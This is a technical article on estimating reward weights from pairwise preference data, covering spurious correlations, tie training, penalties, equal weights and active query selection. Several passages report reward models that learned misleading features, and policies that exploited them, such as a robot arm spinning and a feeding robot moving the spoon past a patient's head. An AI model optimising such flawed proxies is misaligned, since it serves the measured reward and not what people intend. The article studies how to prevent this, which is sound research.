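A feature is spurious if it predicts people's choices in the data even though they don't care about it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze when such features get nonzero weights. Let μ be the average of the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's. For small weights, the fit with unlimited data is approximately 2S⁻¹μ. With one relevant feature, one spurious feature, unit variances and a correlation of ρ, the spurious weight is

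2(μ₂ − ρμ₁)/(1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues conclude that the spurious weight will generally be nonzero if μ₂ or ρ is. But if the Bradley-Terry model holds and includes every relevant feature, μ is approximately Sw/2. If the true spurious weight is also zero, μ₂ = ρμ₁ and the two terms cancel. Correlation then makes the weights less precise but doesn't bias them. The spurious weight stays nonzero only if the feature differs between chosen and rejected options by more or less than its correlation with the relevant feature would predict.

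One cause is imperfect measurement. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a hidden quality score determined which option was better. Both the relevant and the spurious features measured quality with noise, so the best predictor used both. The researchers trained a small neural network on these comparisons, then reversed the spurious correlation. According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work, accuracy on the reversed pairs stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

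Stopping the fit early has a similar effect. Gradient descent reduces the error along each eigenvector at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so in the time-and-distance example the error in the total shrinks at 19 times the rate of the error in the difference. Suppose the true weights are −1 on time and 0 on distance, and the fit starts from zero. When gradient descent has removed 95% of the error in the total, it has removed only 15% of the error in the difference. Stopping there gives weights of about −0.55 on time and −0.40 on distance, even with unlimited data.

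When the correlation is perfect, the data contain nothing that could correct the weights. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same color. They trained neural reward models on 1,000 comparisons per task, then swapped the colors:

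| Task and input | Accuracy, original colors | Accuracy, swapped colors |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, numerical data | 98% | 54% |
| Push, numerical data | 100% | 99% |
| Pick up, camera images | 83% | 17% |
| Pull, camera images | 100% | 5% |

Size and color explained the training choices equally well, so the result depended on which one was easier for the network to use. Increasing the dataset from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the models trained on choices alone.

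More data can help when the correlation has exceptions. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six gridworld tasks with misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Most recorded agents stopped only at the goal, so still water usually indicated success, but an agent can make the water still by stopping anywhere. With 300 labeled pairs on a task that also involved lava, the standard method averaged a return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five runs. Some runs learned to reward reaching the goal, and others learned to reward still water. A few runs still failed with 900 pairs, and the spread across runs became small only at 1,500.

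Chen and colleagues also tested a method that chooses which recordings to compare and sorts them into a ranking. With the same limit of 300 questions, its return on the lava task was 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. In a larger test, it failed in 2 of 25 runs, compared with 6 of 25 for the standard method. That difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Tien and colleagues trained a reward model for a robot arm that produced a poor policy despite its high test accuracy. After training on 52,326 pairs, the model correctly predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences, but a policy trained on it reached its target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward.

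### What the usual remedies assume

Leaving out distance reduces the best-case standard error of the time weight from 0.46 to 0.20. But the fitted weight becomes about −1.84, because it combines the effect of time with the effect of the distance that usually accompanies it. This is harmless if the driver doesn't care about distance, or if the planner will only choose among routes on which time and distance rise together. But if the planner finds a route that is one unit faster and two units longer than another, it scores that route 1.84 higher even though the true reward is 1 lower.

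Removing features that a designer knows are irrelevant can help a great deal. In the study by Tien and colleagues, the robot arm had learned to spin, partly because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data. Performance improved almost linearly as they removed irrelevant features such as joint angles and speeds. Performance didn't improve in the feeding task, where the misleading correlation involved a relevant feature. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model rewarded moving it backward, even past the patient's head.

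The data are a poor guide to which features are irrelevant. A common shortcut is to fit each feature separately and keep those with the largest weights. Chang simulated 1,000 features, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Four were relevant, but one of these had a negative weight that exactly offset the association it gained from its correlation with the other three. With 500 observations, the 80 features with the largest separate weights included all four relevant ones in only 1% of datasets.

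The designer can merge time and distance by adding them and fitting one weight to the sum. That weight has a best-case standard error of only 0.10, because the data determine the combined effect well. Merging assumes that the driver cares equally about one unit of each feature, so the scaling of the features sets the trade-off ratio. If the designer adds minutes to kilometers, the model treats one minute as being as bad as one kilometer.

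**Principal components.** This method replaces the features with their projections onto the eigenvectors of S and discards those with small eigenvalues. For time and distance, it keeps the sum and drops the difference, which is the same as merging them. In general, this amounts to assuming that people have no preferences along directions in which the compared options rarely differ. But the eigenvalues depend on which options the designer showed. Someone with weights of 1 and −1 cares only about the difference, so a model that keeps only the sum would give each option a 50% chance in every comparison.

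Penalties and sign constraints also settle the split partly by assumption.

New questions can provide the missing information if they break the correlation between the features. Suppose the driver answers 25 more questions in which one route is a unit faster and a unit longer than the other. In the best case, the standard error of the difference between the weights falls from 0.89 to 0.37. The same reduction would take 500 more questions of the original kind.

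This remedy makes the weakest assumptions about the intended reward, but it requires that such options exist and that people judge them by the same standards as ordinary ones. These options can be hard to construct when they are texts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite a reply so that it differs mainly in one attribute. Because the rewrite may also change features correlated with that attribute, the paper adds pairs of replies matched with an irrelevant question and labels them as ties, so that features such as bullet points do not raise the reward by themselves.

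Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data, which are pairs of equally good options that differ in spurious features, and pick the winner of each at random. The model gives both options an equal chance of winning only if w·x = 0, so these pairs pull the spurious weights toward zero. They trained a small language model to recommend hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as the age of the building were closely correlated with quality. When they reversed that correlation, accuracy was 64% without ties and 87% with them. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 92%.

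A tie has no effect if the model already scores both options equally, so *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) selects the ties for which a trained model predicts the largest reward difference. In a simulation with a linear reward, 100 ties chosen this way worked about as well as 300 random ones.

Random labels are appropriate only if the two options are equally good. If the designer wrongly treats distance as spurious, random labels will erase a real preference. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* acknowledges that someone has to judge which options are equal, and that ties can't correct errors in that judgment. It also considers pairs in which the better option scores lower on the spurious feature. Each of these pairs reduces the spurious weight faster than a tie does, but too many can make the weight negative, whereas balanced ties stop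 having an effect once it reaches zero.

People can also say why they chose an option. Hwang and colleagues attach a reason such as "the cube is larger" to each comparison, convert it into a direction in the model's feature space, and train the model to account for the choice by differences along that direction. When two tasks were trained together, adding reasons raised accuracy on the pick-up task with swapped colors from 60% to 82%. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. The reasons in these experiments were computer-generated and always correct. People's reasons may be incomplete or wrong, and a model trained this way would then put weight on the wrong feature.

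## How logistic, linear and constrained fits differ on the same data

Weights also depend on the fitting method. Two analysts with the same answers and the same uncorrelated features can report trade-off ratios that differ by a factor of two or more because one fitted a logistic curve and the other a straight line, or because only one added a constraint or a penalty.

### Forty comparisons, several ratios

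Suppose a person compares 40 pairs of options that have two desirable features. In 20 pairs, the options differ only in feature 1, by one unit, and the person picks the option with more of it 19 times. In the other 20, the options differ only in feature 2, by one unit, and the person picks the option with more of it 12 times.

Because no pair involves both features, each fit computes a feature's weight from its win share p alone. The logistic fit returns log(p/(1 − p)). Probit regression, which fits Thurstone's Gaussian model, returns the standard normal quantile of p. Least squares codes a win as +1 and a loss as −1 and returns the average, 2p − 1.

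| Fit | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.94 | 0.41 | 7.3 |
| Probit | 1.64 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Least squares | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Logistic with Firth's correction | 2.56 | 0.39 | 6.7 |
| The same, if feature 1 wins all 20 | 3.71 | 0.39 | 9.6 |

The logistic, probit and least-squares fits all reproduce the observed shares of 95% and 60% exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer one to another. The fits differ only on pairs that the person never saw. Suppose one option has one more unit of feature 1 and the other has five more units of feature 2. The logistic fit predicts that the person picks the first option 71% of the time, probit predicts 65%, and least squares predicts 45%. An optimizer would therefore choose the second option under the least-squares weights and the first under the other two.

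The three curves are almost proportional to each other near 50% and diverge near 0% and 100%. If feature 1 had won 14 of its 20 comparisons, the ratios would have been 2.09, 2.07 and 2.00.

The answers about feature 1 in the last row of the table are separable, so the ratio of 9.6 depends on the strength of Firth's penalty, which adds half an answer to each side. Kosmidis and Firth prove that weaker versions of the penalty also keep the weights finite, and cite a proposal to use one-fifth of the usual strength when predicting rare events. That strength would add a tenth of an answer to each side here and raise the ratio to 13.2.

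An analyst who assumes only that larger reward differences produce more consistent choices can conclude from these answers only that w₁ > w₂ > 0, because feature 1 wins more often than feature 2 and both win more than half the time. Any ratio w₁/w₂ above 1 is compatible with some increasing curve. Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski (*Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model*, 2016) study fits that estimate the direction of the weights and an unknown increasing curve together. Kallus (*Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, 2025) warns that assuming the wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards of a language model, and develops training methods that leave the curve unrestricted.

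With only 40 answers, sampling error matters more than the choice of curve. The 95% Fieller set for the logistic ratio includes every value above 1.4 and some negative values. More answers would reduce the sampling error but not the disagreement between methods. With 4,000 answers in the same proportions, the logistic interval would run from 5.9 to 9.4 and the least-squares interval from 3.7 to 5.7, so the two would not overlap.

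### When a straight line gives the right direction

For some designs, least squares recovers the trade-off ratios even though choice probabilities aren't linear in the reward difference. David Brillinger proved this in 1977 for normally distributed features. Let x be the difference between two options' feature vectors, t = w·x the true reward difference, and y the answer, coded as +1 or −1, whose mean given x is g(t) for some increasing function g. With unlimited data, the least-squares weights are S⁻¹E[yx], where S is the second-moment matrix of x.

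The proof splits x into a part that is proportional to t and a remainder:

x = (Sw/(wᵀSw)) · t + e

The remainder e has no correlation with t. If x is normal with mean zero, e is also independent of t, and therefore of the answer, which depends on x only through t. It contributes nothing to E[yx], so

S⁻¹E[yx] = c · w, with c = E[t·g(t)]/(wᵀSw)

The least-squares weights are the true weights multiplied by a single number c, which cancels in every ratio of weights. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016) give a short proof along these lines in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* and show that c is positive for any increasing curve g. In their simulations, the method performed worse as the curve became closer to symmetric around zero, where c = 0. With pairwise choices, g can't be symmetric in this way because swapping the options must reverse its sign.

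Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extend the result to any fit that minimizes a convex loss, provided the minimum exists. This includes logistic and probit regression, so on suitable data each gives the right direction even if the other's curve is the true one. The features don't have to be normal, as long as the expected value of every combination b·x, given the true reward difference w·x, is a linear function of that difference. Elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses, have this property.

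The argument uses Jensen's inequality, by which averaging the input to a convex function can't raise its average output. For any candidate weights b, suppose each predicted difference b·x is replaced with its average over all pairs that have the same w·x. This can't raise the expected loss, because the answer depends on x only through w·x. By the linearity condition, the average is k·(w·x) for some number k, which is what the weights kw would predict. So no candidate does better than the best multiple of the true weights. Li and Duan also prove that for elliptical features, tests of hypotheses that don't depend on scale, such as w₁ = 2w₂, remain valid under the wrong curve after a suitable rescaling.

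Real features are rarely exactly elliptical. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, limit how far the least-squares direction can then stray. Let R² be the share of the variance in the answers that the linear fit explains. Let ν measure how far the design departs from the linearity condition: for each combination b·x, take the share of its variance that comes from the curved part of its relationship with w·x, and let ν be the largest such share. The angle θ between the true and fitted directions, measured in the geometry that S defines, satisfies

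sin²θ ≤ ν(1 − R²)/(R²(1 − ν))

Duan and Li apply this to two independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, with true weights of 1 and 1/3, for which ν = 2/27. With an R² of 10%, the angle could be as large as 58 degrees for an arbitrary curve but is at most 12.5 degrees for an increasing one.

Even an angle of 12.5 degrees can make least squares return a trade-off ratio of 1.67 when the true ratio is 3. The increasing curve that produces this angle is flat when the reward difference is smaller than 2/3 and rises in a straight line beyond that. A person with this curve guesses at random between similar options and becomes steadily more consistent as the difference grows past 2/3.

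The 40 comparisons fail the linearity condition completely. The reward difference is w₁ when the options differ in feature 1 and w₂ when they differ in feature 2, so it determines x exactly. As a result, ν equals 1 and the bound allows any angle. Surveys that vary one feature at a time, or that build their questions from a few fixed levels, can have a milder form of the same problem. Li and Duan therefore recommend checking the shape of the features' distribution along with the usual diagnostics.

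### Weights that must sum to one

Analysts often require weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so people can read them as percentages. Fixing the sum is harmless in the noiseless model but not under Bradley-Terry, where the size of the weights also determines how consistent the choices should be.

Fitting the 40 comparisons with weights a and 1 − a and a noise scale of 1 gives weights of (1, 0). Under these constraints, a one-unit difference in a feature changes the reward by at most 1, so the model can't predict a win share above 73%. Feature 1 won 95% of its comparisons, and giving it all the weight brings its predicted share as close to that as possible. This leaves the predicted share for feature 2 at 50%. Feature 2 would get no weight even if it had won 14 of its 20 comparisons.

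Dropping the non-negativity requirement but keeping the fixed sum gives worse weights, (1.28, −0.28). The weight on feature 2 is now negative, although the person usually picked the option with more of that feature.

Fitting the noise scale s as well solves this problem. It gives weights of (0.88, 0.12) with s = 0.30. These weights are the ordinary logistic weights divided by their sum, so their ratio is again 7.3. Guessing s instead is not safe, since fixing it at 0.5 gives weights of (0.96, 0.04), a ratio of 22.

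### Bounds and penalties with correlated features

Constraints and penalties have larger effects when features are correlated. In the earlier example of time and distance, with a correlation of 0.9 and 100 answers, both weights should be positive if the features are measured as minutes and kilometers saved. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the logistic fit returns (1.39, −0.39).

The sum of the fitted weights is exactly right. Their difference is 1.78, which is two standard errors from the true value of 0, so about one dataset in 20 would be at least this far off. The table compares the results of several methods on the same answers, using the quadratic approximation to the log-likelihood from the previous section.

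| Method | Weight on time | Weight on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized fit | 1.39 | −0.39 |
| Non-negativity bound | 1.04 | 0 |
| Average over all non-negative weights | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Lasso, penalty of 10 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Ridge, penalty of 10 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Ridge toward equal weights, penalty of 10 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

A non-negativity bound restricts the fit to weights that aren't negative. Here it raises the weight on distance to zero and lowers the weight on time by 0.9 × 0.39 to compensate. The sign is no longer wrong, but the result implies that the driver doesn't care about distance. With these true weights, about 28% of datasets would produce a negative weight on one feature or the other. The bound would turn that weight into an exact zero, so a zero isn't evidence that the driver is indifferent to the feature.

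A Bayesian fit can impose the same bound without this side effect. The fit in the third row multiplies the likelihood by a prior in which all non-negative weights are equally plausible, then takes the average of the resulting distribution instead of its peak. The average gives both features some weight because many positive weights on distance fit nearly as well as zero.

Ridge regression subtracts (λ/2)Σⱼwⱼ² from the log-likelihood, where λ is the penalty. It shrinks a combination of weights more when the data contain less information about it. If the information along an eigenvector is m, ridge multiplies that component of the fit by m/(m + λ). The information is 47.5 along the direction where both weights rise together and 2.5 along the direction where one rises as the other falls. A penalty of 10 therefore multiplies the sum of the weights by 0.83 and their difference by 0.2.

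This helps here only because the true weights are equal; ridge shrinks the difference whether or not it is real. If the true weights were (1, 0), the ridge estimate would average (0.51, 0.31), so a driver who cares only about time would appear to care substantially about distance. The estimated difference would average only 0.2 instead of the true 1, yet its standard error of 0.18 would make it look precise. The likelihood is little help in detecting this error. Relative to its peak at (1.39, −0.39), it is 68% at (1, 0) and 14% at (0.5, 0.5), so neither pair of weights is implausible.

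Ridge can still be the better choice. In this example, its estimate of the difference between the weights has a smaller mean squared error than the unpenalized estimate when the true weights differ by less than about 1.1. Whether they do depends on the person, and the 100 answers provide little evidence either way.

When features are negatively correlated, as when faster routes cost more, ridge pulls in the opposite direction. If the features are minutes and dollars saved, with a correlation of −0.9, the data determine the difference between the weights well but their sum poorly. A penalty of 10 then turns true weights of (1, 0.3) into (0.42, −0.16) on average, so the driver would appear to dislike saving money. A non-negativity bound is useful here because the designer usually knows the sign.

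The lasso subtracts λΣⱼ|wⱼ| and tends to set some weights to exactly zero. In the time-and-distance example, any lasso penalty between about 1 and 26 removes distance and keeps time, although the driver values them equally. If the sampling error had gone the other way, it would have kept distance and removed time. The lasso suits a designer who believes that most features don't matter, but it is a poor way to find out which of two correlated features matters.

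### What a penalty assumes

A ridge penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on each weight, centered on zero with a variance of 1/λ, and the ridge estimate is the peak of the posterior distribution. A penalty of 10 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.32. An analyst who chooses it assumes, with 95% confidence, that a one-unit difference in a feature produces a win share between 35% and 65%. That assumption would be implausible for feature 1, which won 95% of the time in the 40 comparisons.

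The prior also depends on the units. A ridge penalty of 10 on the 40 comparisons gives a ratio of 4.5. If the analyst records feature 2 in units half as large, each difference becomes 2 instead of 1. The weight needed to explain the same choices is then half as large, so the penalty shrinks it less, and the ratio converted back to the original units is 2.3. Putting all features on a common scale avoids an accidental choice of units, but the scale still affects the fitted weights.

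The type and size of the penalty change the ratio even when the features are uncorrelated. The next table includes the hinge loss, explained in the following subsection.

| Fit to the 40 comparisons | Penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with ridge | 1 | 1.81 | 0.34 | 5.4 |
| Logistic with ridge | 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Logistic with lasso | 1 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 10.9 |
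| Logistic with lasso | 2 | 1.73 | 0 | None |
| Hinge loss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge loss with ridge | 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Hinge loss with ridge | 20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |

Ridge lowers the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller because it shrinks large weights most. The lasso raises the ratio because it pulls both weights toward zero with equal force, so the smaller one gets there first. Under a very strong ridge penalty, the logistic weights become proportional to each feature's number of wins above 10. These are 9 and 2, which give a ratio of 4.5, the same as in the least-squares fit.

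Many analysts choose the penalty by held-out accuracy, which would not help with comparisons like these because every pair of positive weights predicts the same winner in all 40, with 31 correct. Held-out likelihood is a better criterion because it also depends on how confident the predictions are, but when the features are correlated, it barely changes with how the fit divides weight between them.

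### Hinge loss and the widest margin

The hinge loss for one comparison is

max(0, 1 − w·s)

where s is the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The loss is zero once the chosen option leads by at least 1, and otherwise rises in a straight line. It comes from the support vector machine, a method for classification.

On the 40 comparisons, the unpenalized hinge fit is (1, 1). Raising the weight on feature 1 from 0 to 1 reduces the loss on its 19 wins and increases it on its one defeat, so the fitted weight reaches 1. Above 1, the loss on the wins is already zero, while the loss on the defeat keeps growing. The same reasoning applies to feature 2, with 12 wins and 8 defeats. The hinge fit therefore depends on which option usually wins but not on how often, and gives both features the same weight. Adding a ridge penalty can move the ratio of the weights anywhere from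 1 to 4.5, as the table shows.

Li and Duan's theorem also covers the hinge loss, because that loss is convex. With elliptically distributed features, the hinge loss would recover the true direction. It fails here because it is combined with a design in which no pair trades one feature off against another.

When the answers are separable, many weight vectors have a hinge loss of zero. The max-margin fit picks the one with the smallest Σⱼwⱼ² among those with w·s ≥ 1 in every comparison. For the driver who answered two questions about minutes and dollars, this is (0.6, 0.8), or 75 cents a minute. The logistic fit approached this ratio as its weights grew, and a ridge-penalized logistic fit also approaches the max-margin direction on separable answers as the penalty shrinks to zero. Any value between 33 cents and $2 a minute is consistent with both answers, so the choice of 75 cents comes from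 the convention of maximizing the margin.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a hinge loss to fit reward weights for a chatbot. They had a language model estimate the probability that a reply had each property on a list, such as containing an apology or judgmental language. These probabilities and those of five broader classes of reply gave 18 to 23 features for each type of request. Because a written policy determined which of several synthetic replies was better, the hinge loss's assumption that preferences contain no noise was more reasonable than it would be for human answers.

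The five class probabilities sum to one, so the comparisons determine their weights only up to an added constant. A ridge penalty fixes that constant by making the five weights sum to zero. Mu and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty of this kind, and picked the largest value that didn't increase ranking errors on test data. This is a sensible way to get small weights, but the penalty then determines whatever the ranking leaves open in the weights. On the 40 comparisons, the same rule would set no upper limit on the penalty, because no ridge penalty changes the predicted winners.

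Mu and colleagues added the weighted sum to the score of an existing reward model, so the size of the weights mattered as well as their ratios. They compared the fitted weights with hand-set ones, evenly spaced from 1 for an ideal reply to −1 for one with disallowed content. With the hand-set weights, only 2.9% of the trained model's refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying these weights by 10 raised this to 67.5%, compared with 76.7% for the fitted weights. The three versions had similar combined scores for avoiding unsafe replies and needless refusals, at 93.1 and 92.9 for the hand-set weights and 94.1 (standard error 0.8) for the fitted ones. Ranking errors were already low with about 300 prompts per type of request, each with four replies.

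### Equal weights

The simplest alternative is to put the features on a common scale, give each one its expected sign, and add them up, without estimating separate weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared this rule with regression and found that the rule often predicted new cases better.

In one study, the task was to predict the faculty's ratings of 111 graduate students from three measures of their record at admission. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, and regression weights fitted to half of the students gave 0.38 on the other half. Equal weights were also slightly better than regression at predicting the grades of 90 students from 10 measures (0.60 versus 0.57). Regression was better (0.46 versus 0.34) in a study that used 11 test scores to distinguish neurosis from psychosis in 861 patients.

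Dawes concluded that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per feature before it predicts better than equal weights. The threshold is probably higher for pairwise comparisons, because a yes-or-no choice carries less information than the mostly numerical outcomes he studied. Dawes noted that the threshold also depends on how correlated the features are and how predictable the outcome is.

Equal weights do well partly because many different weightings produce similar predictions. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that under general conditions, replacing regression weights with equal ones reduces accuracy very little, even on the original data. Dawes notes, for example, that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated.

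Two formulas whose scores correlate at 0.80 can still choose different options. The trade-off ratios in that example differ fourfold, and if X and Y are normally distributed, the formulas disagree about which of two options is better 20% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 between X and Y lowers the disagreement to 12%, but a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 33%. Dawes states that the result seems to hold only if the features aren't negatively correlated. When each option is better on one feature, the differences are negatively correlated, so equal weights are least reliable for the decisions in which the trade-off ratio matters most.

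A constrained model can predict every winner correctly and still fit the data poorly. On the 40 comparisons, a logistic model with one common weight predicts the same winners as the model with two weights, but a likelihood-ratio test rejects the one-weight model (p = 0.005).

Equal weights aren't neutral either. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose a new bullet in the 1970s. Officials couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, so two researchers weighted the three equally. Ballistics experts' ratings of the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so listing them separately in effect gave two-thirds of the weight to a single property of the bullet. Merging them would have given it half.

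Later evidence on prediction is mixed. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, compared methods extensively on real and synthetic data and favored simple weights in most situations that social scientists face. *Simpler Isn't Better*, which partly replicated their work, restricted the simulations to more plausible conditions and recommended keeping regression except where researchers have strong prior knowledge. On 60 real datasets, *Simple Regression Models* (2017) found that equal weights and other simple rules routinely beat state-of-the-art regression, especially with small training sets, but that no single rule predicted well everywhere. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) cautions that the literature on equal weights doesn't establish that linear models generally do better in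 unseen environments.

Some of the advantage comes from knowing the signs. If feature 2 truly wins 60% of the time, a logistic fit to 20 answers will give it a negative weight in 13% of datasets, an error that a rule with fixed signs can't make. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, separated the effect of knowing the signs from the effect of equal weighting. They used 20 datasets in which the task was to say which of two items, such as houses, had the higher value on some outcome. When both methods were given the signs in advance, regression beat equal weights.

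Parpart and colleagues also proved that equal weights are the limit of a Bayesian fit. Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution centered on zero, cut off so that the weight can only have its expected sign. As the prior's variance shrinks toward zero, the data have less and less influence on the fit, and the ratios between the average weights all approach 1. Priors of moderate strength, between this extreme and ordinary regression, predicted best in all 20 datasets, whatever the size of the training set.

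Shrinking the weights toward each other instead of toward zero gives a similar compromise. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, first fit a single common weight, using signs estimated from the data, and then penalize each weight's squared distance from it. In the time-and-distance example, a penalty of 10 gives (0.68, 0.32). The difference between the weights shrinks as much as under ordinary ridge, but their sum, which the data determine well, stays at 1.00. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes a version of the lasso that shrinks the weights toward equality and runs on standard software.

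Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested their method on the same 20 datasets, with 50 training pairs each. It predicted well at every penalty strength, whereas ordinary ridge deteriorated when the penalty was strong. However, both studies reduced each feature to whether an item was above or below the median, which discards the size of the differences that a trade-off ratio describes. The outcomes were also facts such as house prices, not people's preferences. The results therefore support shrinking toward equal weights to predict from few comparisons, but they don't show that people value the features equally.

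## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Shrinking the weights toward equality replaces missing information with an assumption. A designer who can still collect answers can instead choose questions that supply the information. If the person answers without error, five well-chosen questions can determine a trade-off as precisely as about 150 random ones.

### Questions that split the feasible set

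The driver in the earlier example wants to save both minutes and dollars, with weights a and 1 − a, and two answers placed a between 1/4 and 2/3. If the designer now offers this driver a route that saves 3 more minutes and 1 more dollar, the reward difference is 3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a, which is positive for every permitted a. A driver who never errs will accept the route whatever the value of a, so the answer rules nothing out. This holds whenever one option is at least as good on every feature. Such a pair can confirm a weight's sign when the designer is unsure of it, but it gives no information about trade-offs.

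Suppose instead that a route saves p more minutes but costs q more dollars. The driver accepts if pa > q(1 − a), which means a > q/(p + q), so the designer chooses where to cut the interval by setting the price per minute saved. At 10 cents a minute, the cut falls at a = 0.09, which is outside the feasible set, so the designer already knows the answer. Asking whether the driver would pay $11 to save 13 minutes puts the cut at 11/24, the middle of the interval, and either answer removes half of it. Five questions that each halve the remaining interval shrink its width from 0.42 to 0.013. If the cuts fell at random between 0 and 1, reaching that width would take about 150 questions.

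With more features, each question cuts the feasible set along a flat boundary. A cut near the edge usually removes only a small part of the set, but one through the center of gravity removes at least 37% of the volume whichever way the person answers, in any number of dimensions.

### What chosen questions can recover

Many designers can't choose which pairs people compare, a setting Ge and colleagues call passive learning. Noiseless choices between such pairs are enough to predict new choices efficiently, but not always to recover the weights. For example, if one option in every pair is better on both features, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical answers. These vectors are √2 apart, so no estimate can be closer than √2/2 to both, however many pairs people compare.

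The weights become recoverable if the designer can choose the pairs. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, only d − 1 of them are free. The algorithm of Ge and colleagues runs a binary search along each of these directions. It finds the middle of the feasible set along one direction, constructs a pair whose difference vector is perpendicular to the weights there, and keeps the half of the set consistent with the answer. Once the set is narrower than 2ε/√(d − 1) in that direction, the search moves to the next. The true weights end up inside a small box whose center is within ε of them.

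The number of questions grows in proportion to d·log(√d/ε). With ten features and ε = 0.05, six halvings in each of nine directions are enough, or 54 questions. Halving ε adds nine more questions.

This negative result for passive pairs seems to conflict with the positive result of Zhu and colleagues, who bounded the error of the Bradley-Terry fit over the pairs in the dataset. Ge and colleagues extend that bound to a wider class of noise models and turn it into a bound on the weights. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of S, the average of xxᵀ over the pairs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and for some constant C,

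‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (1/√λ) · √((ŵ − w)ᵀS(ŵ − w)) ≤ (C/√λ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

If λ stays above some positive number, passive pairs do recover the weights.

The two results differ in what they assume about errors. Suppose half of the driver's questions have x = (3, 1) and half have x = (1, 3). The eigenvalues of S are 8 and 2, so the pairs are well spread, but one option in each pair is better on both features. A driver who never errs always picks that option, whatever the value of a, so all the information about the trade-off comes from mistakes. Under Bradley-Terry, a driver with a = 1/4 picks the worse route 18% of the time on the first question and 8% on the second, whereas a driver with a = 2/3 does so 9% and 16% of the time. Real drivers may almost never choose a route that is both slower and more expensive, and if they never do, the answers are separable and the fit has no finite solution.

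Noise also makes chosen questions much less efficient. Ge and colleagues handle it by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. If the vote is too close, the algorithm stops searching in that direction, because the weights are probably near the current boundary. For logistic noise, the number of repetitions grows as 1/ε², the same rate as in the passive bound under Bradley-Terry, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. When people err as that model assumes, choosing the pairs improves λ, which can be a large gain, but it doesn't change how quickly the error falls with n.

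### Volume removal and information gain

Bayesian methods allow for noise by keeping a probability distribution over the weights instead of a feasible set with hard edges. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed a selection rule called volume removal:

1. Draw many weight vectors from the current distribution.
2. For each candidate pair, compute the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the first option under each of these weight vectors, and average them to get p̄.
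3. Ask about the pair with the largest 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is the pair with p̄ closest to one half.
4. Multiply the plausibility of each weight vector by the probability it gave to the actual answer, then return to the first step.

The score 2p̄(1 − p̄) is the total plausibility that the answer will remove on average, before rescaling. In a driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues' method approached the true reward faster than methods that either did not choose their questions or did not construct new ones.

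Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this rule. If the two options are identical, every weight vector gives a probability of one half, so p̄ is one half and the pair gets the highest possible score. Yet the answer provides no information, because it halves the plausibility of every weight vector and rescaling reverses this. Bıyık says the method works in practice only because the search tends to stop at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the global one.

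Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain instead. Let H(p) be the entropy of a choice with probability p, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the choice is certain. The information gain of a question is

H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the weight vectors

The first term is high when the designer can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure even with known weights, as in a near-tie. The rule therefore favors questions that are easy for the person to answer but whose answers are hard for the designer to predict.

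The table shows the results of applying both rules to the driver. The calculations treat every a between 1/4 and 2/3 as equally plausible and use the Bradley-Terry model with weights a and 1 − a.

| Offer | Average chance of acceptance | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical route | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Save 1.3 minutes, pay $1.10 more | 50% | 0.50 | 0.015 |
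| Save 13 minutes, pay $11 more | 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
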